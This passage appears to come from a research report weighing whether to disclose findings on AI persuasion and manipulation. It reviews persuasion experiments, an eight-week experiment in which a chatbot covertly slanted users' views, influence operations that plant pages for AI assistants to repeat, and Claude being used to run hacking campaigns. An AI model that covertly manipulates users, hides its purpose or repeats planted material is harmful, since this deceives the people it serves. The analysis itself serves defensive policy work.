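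In the same July post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that affected systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and restricted access to the findings.

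The companies did publish the remedy, which is to move to newer standards based on different mathematics. Defenders can do this without knowing the weaknesses, so the details would add little to their protection. Attackers could use the details against any system that had not yet moved. The companies had planned to take several years to make the change and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

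Withholding details left outsiders unable to check the findings or work out which of their systems to move first. Rumours also spread before the companies spoke. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported online speculation about AI breakthroughs in late November, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Otto also wrote about the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 cryptographers advise on how to disclose a break and communicate with those affected.

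Secrecy may not last. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others might too. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Withholding the methods therefore gains time, which is valuable because defenders can use it.

### Whether manipulation meets the same conditions

Coordinated disclosure works when there is an owner to notify, a fix, a way to distribute the fix, and a date by which most of the risk has passed. Findings about manipulation vary in how well they meet these conditions. The table compares the VirtualBox flaw with two such findings. One is a gap in a particular chatbot's safeguards, such as a prompt that gets it to write deceptive messages it would normally refuse to write. The other is a technique that works on people, such as repeating their worries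 back to them.

| Condition | VirtualBox flaw | Gap in one chatbot's safeguards | Technique that works on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner to notify | Oracle | The company that runs the chatbot | Nobody |
| Fix | A corrected program | Retraining or a filter, which may be incomplete | Warnings and education, with uncertain effects |
| Way to distribute it | A software update | A change on the company's own servers | Reaching people one by one |
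| Date when the risk ends | When users have updated | When the change takes effect, unless attackers find a way round it | None |

The lack of an owner matters most, because the best argument for disclosing software flaws is that it makes owners act. Publicity may make an owner more than twice as likely to release a fix, but that benefit disappears when there is no owner. A researcher who gave 90 days' notice of the worries trick would put pressure only on AI companies, if anyone, and they control only their own chatbots.

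HAWK had no good fix either, but its designers could withdraw it before anyone depended on it. Nobody can do the same with people's enjoyment of being listened to. The December weaknesses are a closer match in that they affected systems in daily use, but those systems have a replacement, and their owners can schedule its installation.

A delay is also harder to justify when the risk has no end date. Project Zero holds back the details of a vulnerability for 30 days after a fix because many users install the fix in that time. If a research team held back the worries trick for 30 days, people would be just as vulnerable to it on day 31, unless someone had used the time to prepare a defence.

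The empirical studies of software disclosure apply only partly to AI manipulation. They suggest that attackers react to publication, sometimes quickly, and people who run influence operations may do the same. But the benefits the studies measured came from software fixes, and there is no such fix for a technique that works on people. The success of disclosure in software is therefore weak evidence that publishing such a technique helps defenders more than attackers.

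### Where the analogy holds

The analogy works much better for a flaw in a system that someone controls. Suppose a researcher discovers that a platform's software for finding fake accounts ignores any account that waits a week before its first post. The platform can change that rule for every account at once. The researcher can tell the platform privately, agree on a deadline and publish afterwards. The published trick then no longer works, although attackers may look for another way round.

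A gap in a chatbot's safeguards is similar to a flaw in ordinary software, but easier to deal with in one way, because the company can change the model on its own servers and users don't have to install anything. However, retraining may make the gap harder to use without closing it, so someone has to test whether the fix worked. The same wording may also get past other companies' models, so a company that fixes its own chatbot and then lets the researcher publish could expose everyone else's.

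Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose ways to report flaws in general-purpose AI systems. They come from software security, machine learning, law and other fields, and they argue that the arrangements for reporting AI flaws lag far behind those for software. They make three main recommendations:

- Researchers should use standard report forms and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that companies can reproduce a flaw and judge how urgent it is.
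- AI companies should run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws, with legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. Without this protection, someone who tests a chatbot's safeguards may risk losing their account or facing legal action.
- The field should build shared infrastructure to pass reports on to everyone a flaw may affect, because many flaws carry over from one company's system to another's.

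Shared infrastructure would help when a trick works on several chatbots. But it would also put sensitive reports in front of more people, which may be risky. In software, Google Project Zero normally declines to share its vulnerability reports with third parties before publication because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks and slower fixes.

These proposals could apply to manipulation whenever an AI system's behaviour is part of the problem. A single study may contain findings about both an AI system and how people respond to manipulation. Suppose the team that studied the worries trick also found that one company's chatbot would readily hide its purpose from the people it talked to. The team could report that behaviour to the company, give it time to retrain the chatbot, and then publish. No company would be responsible for the fact that people respond to the trick, so the team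 would have to judge separately how much an attacker could gain from that finding.

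## Estimating what attackers gain from persuasion experiments

An attacker can learn from a persuasion experiment what chatbots are capable of, for example that they can change people's minds better than a trained human can. The attacker can also learn techniques, such as which instructions make a chatbot change more minds.

News that chatbots persuade people can attract attackers who had never considered using AI. This effect fades quickly, and by 2026 most people planning an influence operation have probably heard the news. Know-how makes attackers more effective. This gain is their uplift (u in the weighing formula), or how much more they can do with a finding or tool than without it.

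### What makes AI more persuasive

Much of the public know-how comes from a 2025 study of 19 models, published in *Science* by the UK AI Security Institute and academic researchers. Its three experiments involved 76,977 people. Simon puts the average effect of a conversation at about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Depending on the model, that was 41% to 52% more than the effect of a single static message.

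The team found that extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by as much as 51%, and the choice of instructions by as much as 27%. The most effective instructions were to pack answers with facts and evidence. Larger models persuaded people more, but tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics had little effect. *Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026) reports that the density of information explained 44% of persuasive impact.

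Some of these findings are easier for attackers to use than others. Anyone can tell a chatbot to give more facts, but training a model for persuasion takes data, money and skill. The result on tailoring also helps attackers, because it spares them the expense of collecting personal details about voters.

The team checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An honest campaigner would have to weigh that loss of accuracy, but an attacker may not care about it.

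Hause Lin and colleagues mostly provided new information in their 2025 study in *Nature*. They randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), the conversations shifted people's preferences several times as much as typical political advertisements do. The size of the shift was surprising because voters in a national campaign have already heard a great deal about the candidates.

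The *Nature* study also supports the know-how from the *Science* study, because the AI was less persuasive when the researchers told it to avoid factual claims. The AI was also less persuasive when it tried to answer objections in advance, but this result is harder to use because the AI may have done so mostly with people who had already objected and were harder to persuade.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether lying helps persuasion. In the *Science* study, accuracy fell as persuasion rose, while in the *Nature* study, accuracy made no difference to how much people's views shifted. Both results could be true if a model that has to produce a great many claims starts to run out of true ones. False claims would then be no more persuasive for being false, but an attacker willing to use them would not run out of claims.

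### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues used this know-how in the experiments they reported in June 2026. For the tests on political views, they gave their models the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in the *Science* study, which several of the team had co-written.

The analysis covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of the four experiments, each participant discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a persuader, without knowing whether it was an AI or a human. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far views moved on a 100-point scale.

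| Human persuaders | How the researchers chose them | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | From an online survey panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | The best of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | From a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

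The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching improved their results by 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

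The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. It lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, which left it tied with the coached debaters. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Slowing the AI also made it less enjoyable to talk to, so the drop in claims may not fully explain why it lost its lead.

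A fake human account that answers in a second with 300 words looks like a machine. To make it pass as a person, an attacker has to slow it down and shorten its replies, which removes most of the AI's advantage. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as coached world-class debaters, and it needs no wages. For a covert operation, the main gain from AI may therefore be cheap skilled labour rather than superhuman persuasion.

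In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that donations this small may be weak evidence about larger ones.

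When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An attacker who wants to influence a vote would therefore have to reach people shortly before the vote, or repeatedly. This doesn't hinder a fraudster, who only needs the victim to stay convinced until the money has gone.

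The June study revealed more about how persuasive AI is than about how to persuade people. It found that AI persuades better than experts, even when the experts prepare. Its practical lessons for attackers were that length and speed matter, that Claude Opus 4.6 was the most persuasive model tested, and that coaching human persuaders is probably a waste of money.

### When people talk about something else

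In all of these studies, researchers paid people to sit through the conversation. An attacker usually has to get people to talk first, and may fail. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much this difference matters.

They built their own chatbot, similar to ChatGPT, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

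- In the stealth group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It did so for eight weeks, briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally.
- The control group used the same chatbot without the secret instruction.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

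Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved support by 21 percentage points. The stealth campaign would have moved it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero.

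Part of the gap arose because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks it had raised the subject with only a third of the group, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the stealth group never encountered the subject.

But rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of encountering the chatbot's argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives an estimate of the effect on people the argument reached, which Velez and colleagues put at 0.068, still less than a fifth of 0.36. So failing to reach people accounts for roughly a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and the argument's weaker effect on the people it reached accounts for a factor of about five.

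One reason for the weakness is that the stealth conversations contained little argument, with a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open conversation. Another is that the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, while many of the stealth remarks were days or weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimate for those reached was twice as high, at 0.14, although these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

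The chatbot could have pushed harder, but people would have been more likely to notice. Even with restrained instructions, the stealth group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

A real campaign might do worse than this experiment, because the researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. But it could also do better, because they only gave the chatbot an instruction and did not train it to persuade, and training was the most powerful method in the *Science* study. In an earlier test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly favoured social media for some of them. That moved views by 0.168 standard deviations, with 0.101 remaining three weeks later, so a hidden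 slant can evidently work when the user is already discussing the subject.

The attacker in this experiment also had an unusual advantage, because it owned the chatbot and had thousands of regular users. Most attackers start with a fake account and a stranger who has no reason to reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operation writes to 100,000 people and 1% of them talk for long enough to shift by 10 points. The average shift across everyone it wrote to is 0.1 points. Using the best instructions from the *Science* study might raise that to 0.127 points, while getting 2% of people to talk that long would raise it to 0.2.

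Attackers can improve those odds by targeting places where people already argue. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where members post their opinions and invite others to change them. Helped by invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor, the accounts were better at changing minds than about 98% of human users. But the few people who visit a forum to be proved wrong may be easier to persuade than most voters.

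### What limits influence operations

How much a persuasion paper helps an attacker depends on what was holding the attacker back. Researchers disagree about whether that is a lack of persuasive skill, the labour of producing material or the difficulty of reaching an audience.

Olejnik, a research fellow in war studies at King's College London, thinks AI removes the first two limits together. He argues that attackers can influence people just by producing large volumes of plausible claims, and can do so continuously, in any language, from a single laptop. He also sees the research as usable know-how, calling persuasion training and fact-heavy instructions practical options for anyone who wants to change more minds per conversation. He expects attackers to run freely available models on their own computers, because AI companies can detect and cut off operations that use their services.

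His argument conflates two kinds of volume. The experiments show that more claims within a conversation persuade the person having it, but not that more posts or articles persuade a public that hasn't asked for them. The French agency's 70 fake news sites published plenty of articles, and Anthropic found no sign that those articles had spread.

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as a separate, unsettled question. On that view, attackers may already gain a great deal from AI without any help from persuasion research, because it saves them labour by drafting plans and translating articles.

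Simon and Tadepalli think attention is the scarce resource. Simon says being persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli says AIs can win a debate but "can't make you listen". He also argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them.

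That absence is some evidence, but it would be stronger if successful operations were easy to detect. Thousands of private conversations might leave no public traces, unlike a network of fake news sites, and a small shift in opinion is hard to attribute to any one cause.

Linch reaches a similar view with more doubt. He places AI's overall persuasive ability between an ordinary person's and an average professional's, even though it has beaten experts in experiments. He gives more weight to its apparently modest real-world effects than to tests he considers contrived. But he thinks the tests may underestimate AI because researchers cannot ethically let it lie and manipulate as freely as an attacker would. His main example is the Reddit experiment.

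Some operations may not be trying to persuade anyone. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) interviewed Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University about the Russian campaign Storm-1516. It spread invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, including one that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. The researchers could track each story by counting posts on X that combined words hardly anyone had used together before, such as "Zelenskyy" and "Cartier".

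They followed 11 of these stories. In the week after a story appeared, it made up on average about 8% of all discussion of Zelenskyy on X. Linvill thinks the aim is to change what people talk about, not what they believe, partly because politicians may mistake the talk for public opinion. The 8% figure comes from counting words, so it presumably includes posts that mock or debunk a story and doesn't measure how many people believed it. Still, the campaign reached its audience through influencers who already had one, so a paper on how to win a 14-minute conversation would have been of little use to it.

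For political operations, the evidence favours Simon and Tadepalli, with one correction. In the field experiment, people who came across the chatbot's argument in passing hardly changed their views either, so reaching people isn't enough. Attackers lack people who will discuss the subject at length, and most of the published know-how covers what to say to such people once they have been found.

### How large the uplift can be, and for whom

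Cost estimates give a rough upper limit on how much AI persuasion as a whole can add to a campaign. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign with a fixed budget could therefore persuade 1.3 to 2.1 times as many voters by using AI. The papers account for only part of that gain, because an attacker who had never read one could still use a chatbot to persuade voters more cheaply.

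If harm is proportional to how far people's views move, the *Science* study's results give a more direct estimate of u. An attacker who replaced ordinary instructions with the best ones would move views at most 27% further, so u would be at most 0.27. That is close to 0.3, the value at which publishing a persuasion finding did as much harm as good in the earlier worked example, which used invented numbers.

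In practice, u is probably well below 0.27, because much of an influence operation's harm comes from posts, articles and fake videos, which better conversations don't improve. If conversations caused a tenth of the harm, u would be about 0.03. Attackers could also guess that a chatbot should give plenty of facts, or learn this by trying different instructions, so their counterfactual possession is high.

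Training could add as much as 51%, but few attackers could do it. If the chance that attackers can apply the finding is 0.1 instead of the 0.3 in the worked example, publishing it adds 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.51 = 0.015 of the expected harm, less than the 0.027 that publication prevents. Releasing an already trained model would remove that obstacle. With the chance back at 0.3, the added harm would be 0.046 and the security value would be negative. Releasing transcripts marked with how far each person's views moved, which the UK AI Security Institute withholds, would help attackers in a similar way.

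A small uplift can still matter, because an attacker doesn't need to move everyone. A shift of one percentage point is enough to decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge.

The attackers who gain most are those who already have people talking to them but lack the means to do their own research. A small firm that sends text messages for political campaigns could use better instructions the day they are published. So could a fraud ring that spends weeks chatting with each victim, and it may do more harm than the political firm, since one success can cost someone their savings. A large state agency would probably learn little from published research because it could run its own tests. A lone activist could copy the instructions but might have nobody to use them on. Companies that own popular chatbots have the largest audiences, but they can also do this research themselves.

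Attackers would gain more if they could get their messages into the answers of assistants that people already consult. Attackers usually struggle to get people's attention, but a user who asks an assistant about a candidate is already interested, and may trust the answer more than a stranger's message. Attackers don't need to control the assistant, since publishing material that it finds in a web search and repeats may be enough.

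Some attackers are already trying this. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes a sham American think tank invented by a marketing firm that has the Israeli government as a client. The firm issued over 100 reports in the think tank's name in just over a week, apparently to influence what search engines and AI assistants tell people. In October 2026, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports concern that foreign governments could manipulate chatbots in this way to make disinformation look legitimate.

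It is uncertain how many opinions this could change. Political questions are still a small part of what people ask chatbots. In one week of September 2026, elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude. But when someone chooses to ask a question, the answer is more like the social media test, in which a hidden slant had a clear effect, than like a passing remark about basic income. Velez and colleagues also think feeding a chatbot biased sources could have larger effects than their instruction did.

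Attackers would therefore gain the most from learning how to get attention. A paper that showed which planted web pages AI assistants repeat, or how to keep a reluctant stranger talking, could help an influence operation more than another experiment in which AI persuades participants who are paid to listen.

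## Checking whether published techniques were later adopted

Experiments can suggest what attackers might gain from published research, and the historical record shows some of what they have done with it. But a technique that appears in a paper and later in an influence operation may not have come from the paper. Researchers and attackers follow the same advances in AI, so both may try a new technique within months of its becoming possible.

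### A test for adoption

Four questions help to tell whether publication led attackers to adopt a technique:

- Did they start after publication? An earlier start rules publication out, but a later one proves little. Investigators also know only when they first noticed the technique, which may be long after attackers began using it.
- Does their version contain details that could only have come from the publication? Some mapmakers drew invented streets so that they could recognise copies of their maps. An odd feature of published code can give a copy away in the same manner.
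- Is there evidence that they read it, such as internal messages, testimony or an approach to the researchers?
- Did they have another route to the technique, or to the same result?

Copied details and evidence that attackers read a publication can establish that they used it. Only the answer to the last question, whether they would have had the technique without the publication, shows how much difference it made.

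The table applies the test to four well-known cases.

| Case | Use after publication? | Copied details? | Evidence of reading? | Another route? | Link to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated faces | Yes, within a year | Yes | Not needed, since a website supplied the faces | Stolen photos | Strong for the released model |
| Personality from Facebook likes | Yes, about a year later | A similar method, with new data | Yes | Ordinary voter data | Strong for the idea |
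| AI survey respondents | No confirmed use | None known | None known | Paid human fraudsters, or inventing a whole poll | None shown |
| AI-run hacking | Yes | None known | None known | Public tools and better models | Unproven |

### Computer-generated faces

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced StyleGAN, a system from the chip company Nvidia that makes realistic pictures of people who do not exist. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two models against each other. One produces images, the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and both improve. StyleGAN scored almost 20% better than a traditional design on a standard measure of image quality.

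Nvidia released the code and a trained model in February 2019. That month a programmer used them to build This Person Does Not Exist, a website that showed a new fake face each time the page loaded. From then on, anyone could download a fake face without reading the paper or running the code.

In December 2019, Facebook reported the first large network to use such faces. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US*, linked it to Epoch Media Group, an American media organisation, and people in Vietnam working for it. Fake accounts posing as Americans joined Facebook groups and posted material from The BL, a media company. Facebook removed 610 Facebook accounts, 89 pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts.

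Facebook had shared some of the accounts with the research firm Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The two groups found dozens of generated faces and knew of no earlier large-scale use of such faces, according to DFRLab (2019). Other accounts in the network used photos from elsewhere online, some of which did not match the account holder's supposed sex.

Several later operations also used AI-generated faces. The Next Web reported in September 2020 that Graphika suspected 12 profile pictures in a Chinese network of being AI-generated and thought the tactic had "exploded in the last year". DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets using AI-generated faces in Argentina* (2021) describes a network in which a large proportion of the accounts used them. OPB's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (2022) reports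 that by the end of 2022, Meta, Facebook's parent company, was finding such faces in more than two-thirds of the influence operations it removed.

The generated faces also had their eyes in about the same place in every image, because Nvidia's researchers had lined up the training photos that way. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, used this to search a random sample of active Twitter accounts. They estimated that at least 0.021% to 0.044% had GAN-generated faces, or around 10,000 accounts active each day. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) found 7,723 such accounts on Twitter, a rate of 0.052%, and noted that most generated profile pictures seemed to come from This Person Does Not Exist.

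These rates are far lower than Meta's two-thirds because Meta counted operations that used any generated faces, while the Twitter studies looked at accounts of every kind, most of which belong to ordinary people.

The link to publication is therefore strong, but it is to the released model and the website built on it, not to the paper alone.

Generated faces probably added little harm, because operators could already use stolen photos. A generated face does have one advantage, which is that nobody can trace it to a real person with a reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture online. But Facebook removed the BL network because of its accounts' behavior, and its automatic systems had already caught many of them. The faces do not explain the network's reach either. About 55 million accounts followed its pages, the vast majority of them outside the United States, and it had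 spent up to $9.5 million on advertising.

Publication also helped people recognise generated faces. In 2019, investigators pointed to flaws such as an inconsistent neckline in one portrait, and Good Morning America's *Facebook's latest takedown has a twist* showed viewers that example. Yang and colleagues released their detection code with advice for ordinary users. For a few years, a fake profile may have been easier to spot with a generated face than with a stolen photo of an obscure person.

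That advantage has since shrunk, because newer image generators do not always put the eyes in the same place. Operators still use generated faces. In May 2025, Meta reported a Chinese network aimed at Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan that had made profile photos with AI. The evidence for 2026 is more general. *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Neal Rothschild, 2026) describes a wider trade in fake voices, images and identities. One example is the engineering consultancy Arup, which lost more than $25 million after an employee joined a video call with fake versions of its executives. StyleGAN's release can hardly explain fakes made with other systems.

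### Personality from Facebook likes

In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published a study of more than 58,000 volunteers who had shared their Facebook likes, many of whom had also taken a personality test. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict people's traits from their likes. Given one Democrat and one Republican, it correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. It predicted personality less well. Its best personality result was for openness to experience, where its estimates correlated with the test scores at 0.43, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation between people (0.43²). The researchers warned that companies and governments could use such predictions without people's knowledge.

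Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, wanted American campaigns to buy advertising tailored to voters' personalities. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later found that the Cambridge research had attracted the company's interest. A deal with the researchers fell through, so in 2014 the company turned to Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the same university. His app paid people to take a personality test and collected their likes. It also collected data about their friends, which Facebook then allowed. About 270,000 people installed the app, and Facebook estimated that the app had exposed the data of up to 87 million.

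The company therefore took from the research the idea that a personality test and a list of likes are enough to build a model that can profile people who never took the test. It got its data elsewhere, and the idea was of little use without data. To borrow Lewis and colleagues' comparison, the paper was one piece of the puzzle and Facebook's rules were another.

Regulators mainly objected to how the company had obtained the data. In 2019 the FTC found that it had deceived users, partly because the app told them it would not collect their names or other identifying information. Britain's Information Commissioner fined Facebook £500,000 in 2018 for failing to protect the data. After completing her office's investigation of the company in 2020, she reported that most of its methods were well known and used commonly available technology. Its claim to hold thousands of pieces of data on each American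 adult appeared exaggerated, and some of its own staff had doubted its predictions were reliable.

No public experiment shows that the profiles changed votes. The best evidence that such targeting can work comes from product advertising. In 2017 Sandra Matz, Kosinski and two colleagues reported field experiments that reached 3.5 million people, in which advertisements that matched people's personalities got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. Other researchers objected that Facebook's software, rather than chance, had decided who saw each advertisement, so the groups may already have differed. In the *Science* study of AI persuasion, tailoring had little effect.

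This case has the best evidence that an attacker knew of the research and acted on it. But it is weak evidence that publishing the research caused much political harm, because the technique may not have worked and campaigns could also target voters using electoral rolls and consumer data. The research did help motivate the misuse of millions of people's data, which was a harm in itself.

### AI survey respondents

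Opinion polls are a target for manipulation because politicians and journalists treat them as evidence of what the public thinks. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes online surveys as an invented person and remembers its earlier answers. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions researchers use to catch careless respondents and simple bots.

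A single added instruction could bias the agent's answers. It normally named China as America's main military rival in 86.3% of trials, but did so in only 11.7% after Westwood told it never to give answers that were negative towards China. He also calculated that 10 to 52 biased respondents would be enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which had an average of about 1,600 respondents. The agent cost about five cents to run on a survey that might pay $1.50.

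Westwood published the code that generated the answers but withheld the scripts that entered them into the survey website. The agent's abilities do not seem to depend on anything secret, though. For *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) built their own agent with small, freely available models on one computer, and it also passed the attention checks in a test survey. This suggests that anyone who had the idea could have carried it out, but since the team knew of Westwood's work, it does not prove that attackers would have had the idea without him.

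Survey firms were already working on the problem before Westwood's paper appeared. In May 2025, Prolific, a large survey platform, introduced a check for people who paste in chatbot answers. It launched a check for AI agents in February 2026. Gordon (2026) announced the new check for the company in *Authenticity checks* and cited Westwood's paper as the demonstration that agents could get through. A second firm, CloudResearch, monitors how participants behave on their devices while they answer. Moss, in *AI and the Future of Survey Fraud*, says the company had been anticipating AI agents before the paper. By the test for adoption, which applies to defenders too, the paper may have hastened Prolific's new check but does not account for the whole response.

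Several teams have looked for the abuse that Westwood warned about:

- *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Its checks flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon's MTurk, and at most 1% everywhere else. The flagged responses were of poor quality and looked more like the work of older, simpler bots than of AI agents.
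- Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6% of respondents (on Prolific) and 41% (on MTurk) failed at least one of their five best tests for AI. Among people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed. Some of the online failures may have been people who looked up answers or pasted in text.
- Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with the surveys and other studies they had completed. The workers had used ChatGPT's help in 1% of 712,930 submissions, with no detectable increase between December 2022 and February 2026. This measures people who consult a chatbot, not agents that work alone, and only the last few months came after Westwood's paper.

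The first of these studies has a conflict of interest because Prolific funded it and supplied the detection tool. Westwood told Retraction Watch, in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that nobody outside the company can verify the results because it has not made the tool available. Zhang and colleagues' study is more useful here because it tested Westwood's method directly. The researchers gave AI agents an extended version of his published instructions, and their tests caught every agent that worked without human help.

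One agent did evade the tests, but a specialist had built it with full knowledge of them and could try it on the survey repeatedly. It took an average of 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person. Each completed survey cost $6.23 to produce and paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use such an agent to earn money.

Someone who wanted to change a poll might still pay for it, since the 10 to 52 respondents in Westwood's calculation would cost about $60 to $320 at $6.23 each. The larger obstacles are learning which tests a survey uses and getting enough accounts onto a survey panel and into the sample for a particular poll. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that he showed only that an agent can complete a survey, which is far easier than maintaining fake identities on a panel that monitors its members over time. Two of them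 have ties to Prolific, but the distinction is sound, and Westwood accepts that an attacker would have to get bogus accounts into the sample.

There were also easier ways to corrupt a poll. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global business in which people fill out surveys dishonestly for money. The owner of a polling firm can also fake a whole poll without having to get past the firm's checks. In August 2026, a firm called Median Strategies admitted inventing the results of two surveys. One had put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which her opponent later won by half a point. Two months later, Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) reported a similar confession from Wedgewood Polls in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*. The firm had given them fraudulent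 raw data.

So far there is no confirmed case of anyone using Westwood's technique to change a poll. This is only modest reassurance, because ten well-made fake respondents in a sample of 1,600 would be hard to find, and Westwood himself doubts that anyone can measure the problem exactly. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, also found that no single method reliably removes bogus respondents.

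### AI-run hacking

The last case is a way of organising hacking attacks that influence operations could also use. In November 2025, Anthropic described a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had Claude do most of the hacking against roughly thirty targets, while people chose the targets and approved important steps. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every class of actor it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

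The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so all of it was bound to come after the November report, whatever had inspired it. This order of events is consistent with the November report having taught others the method, but also with almost any other explanation.

Better models are a more likely cause. An AI system can run an attack only if it can reliably complete a long series of technical steps. Once models could do that, hackers who already used them for single tasks had an obvious reason to hand over more of the work. Anthropic credits the models' skills with closing the gap between state agencies and individuals. If better models caused the change, many kinds of attackers would have adopted the method at about the same time even without Anthropic's publications.

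Attackers also had other places to learn it. Anthropic says that publicly available hacking frameworks reproduce much of the same arrangement. And in August 2025, three months before the report on the Chinese group, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. People directed that operation more closely, but it shows that a different class of attacker was already moving toward the same arrangement.

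Publication may also have changed what investigators noticed. After describing the pattern once, Anthropic knew what to look for and could have recognised later examples it would previously have missed or described differently.

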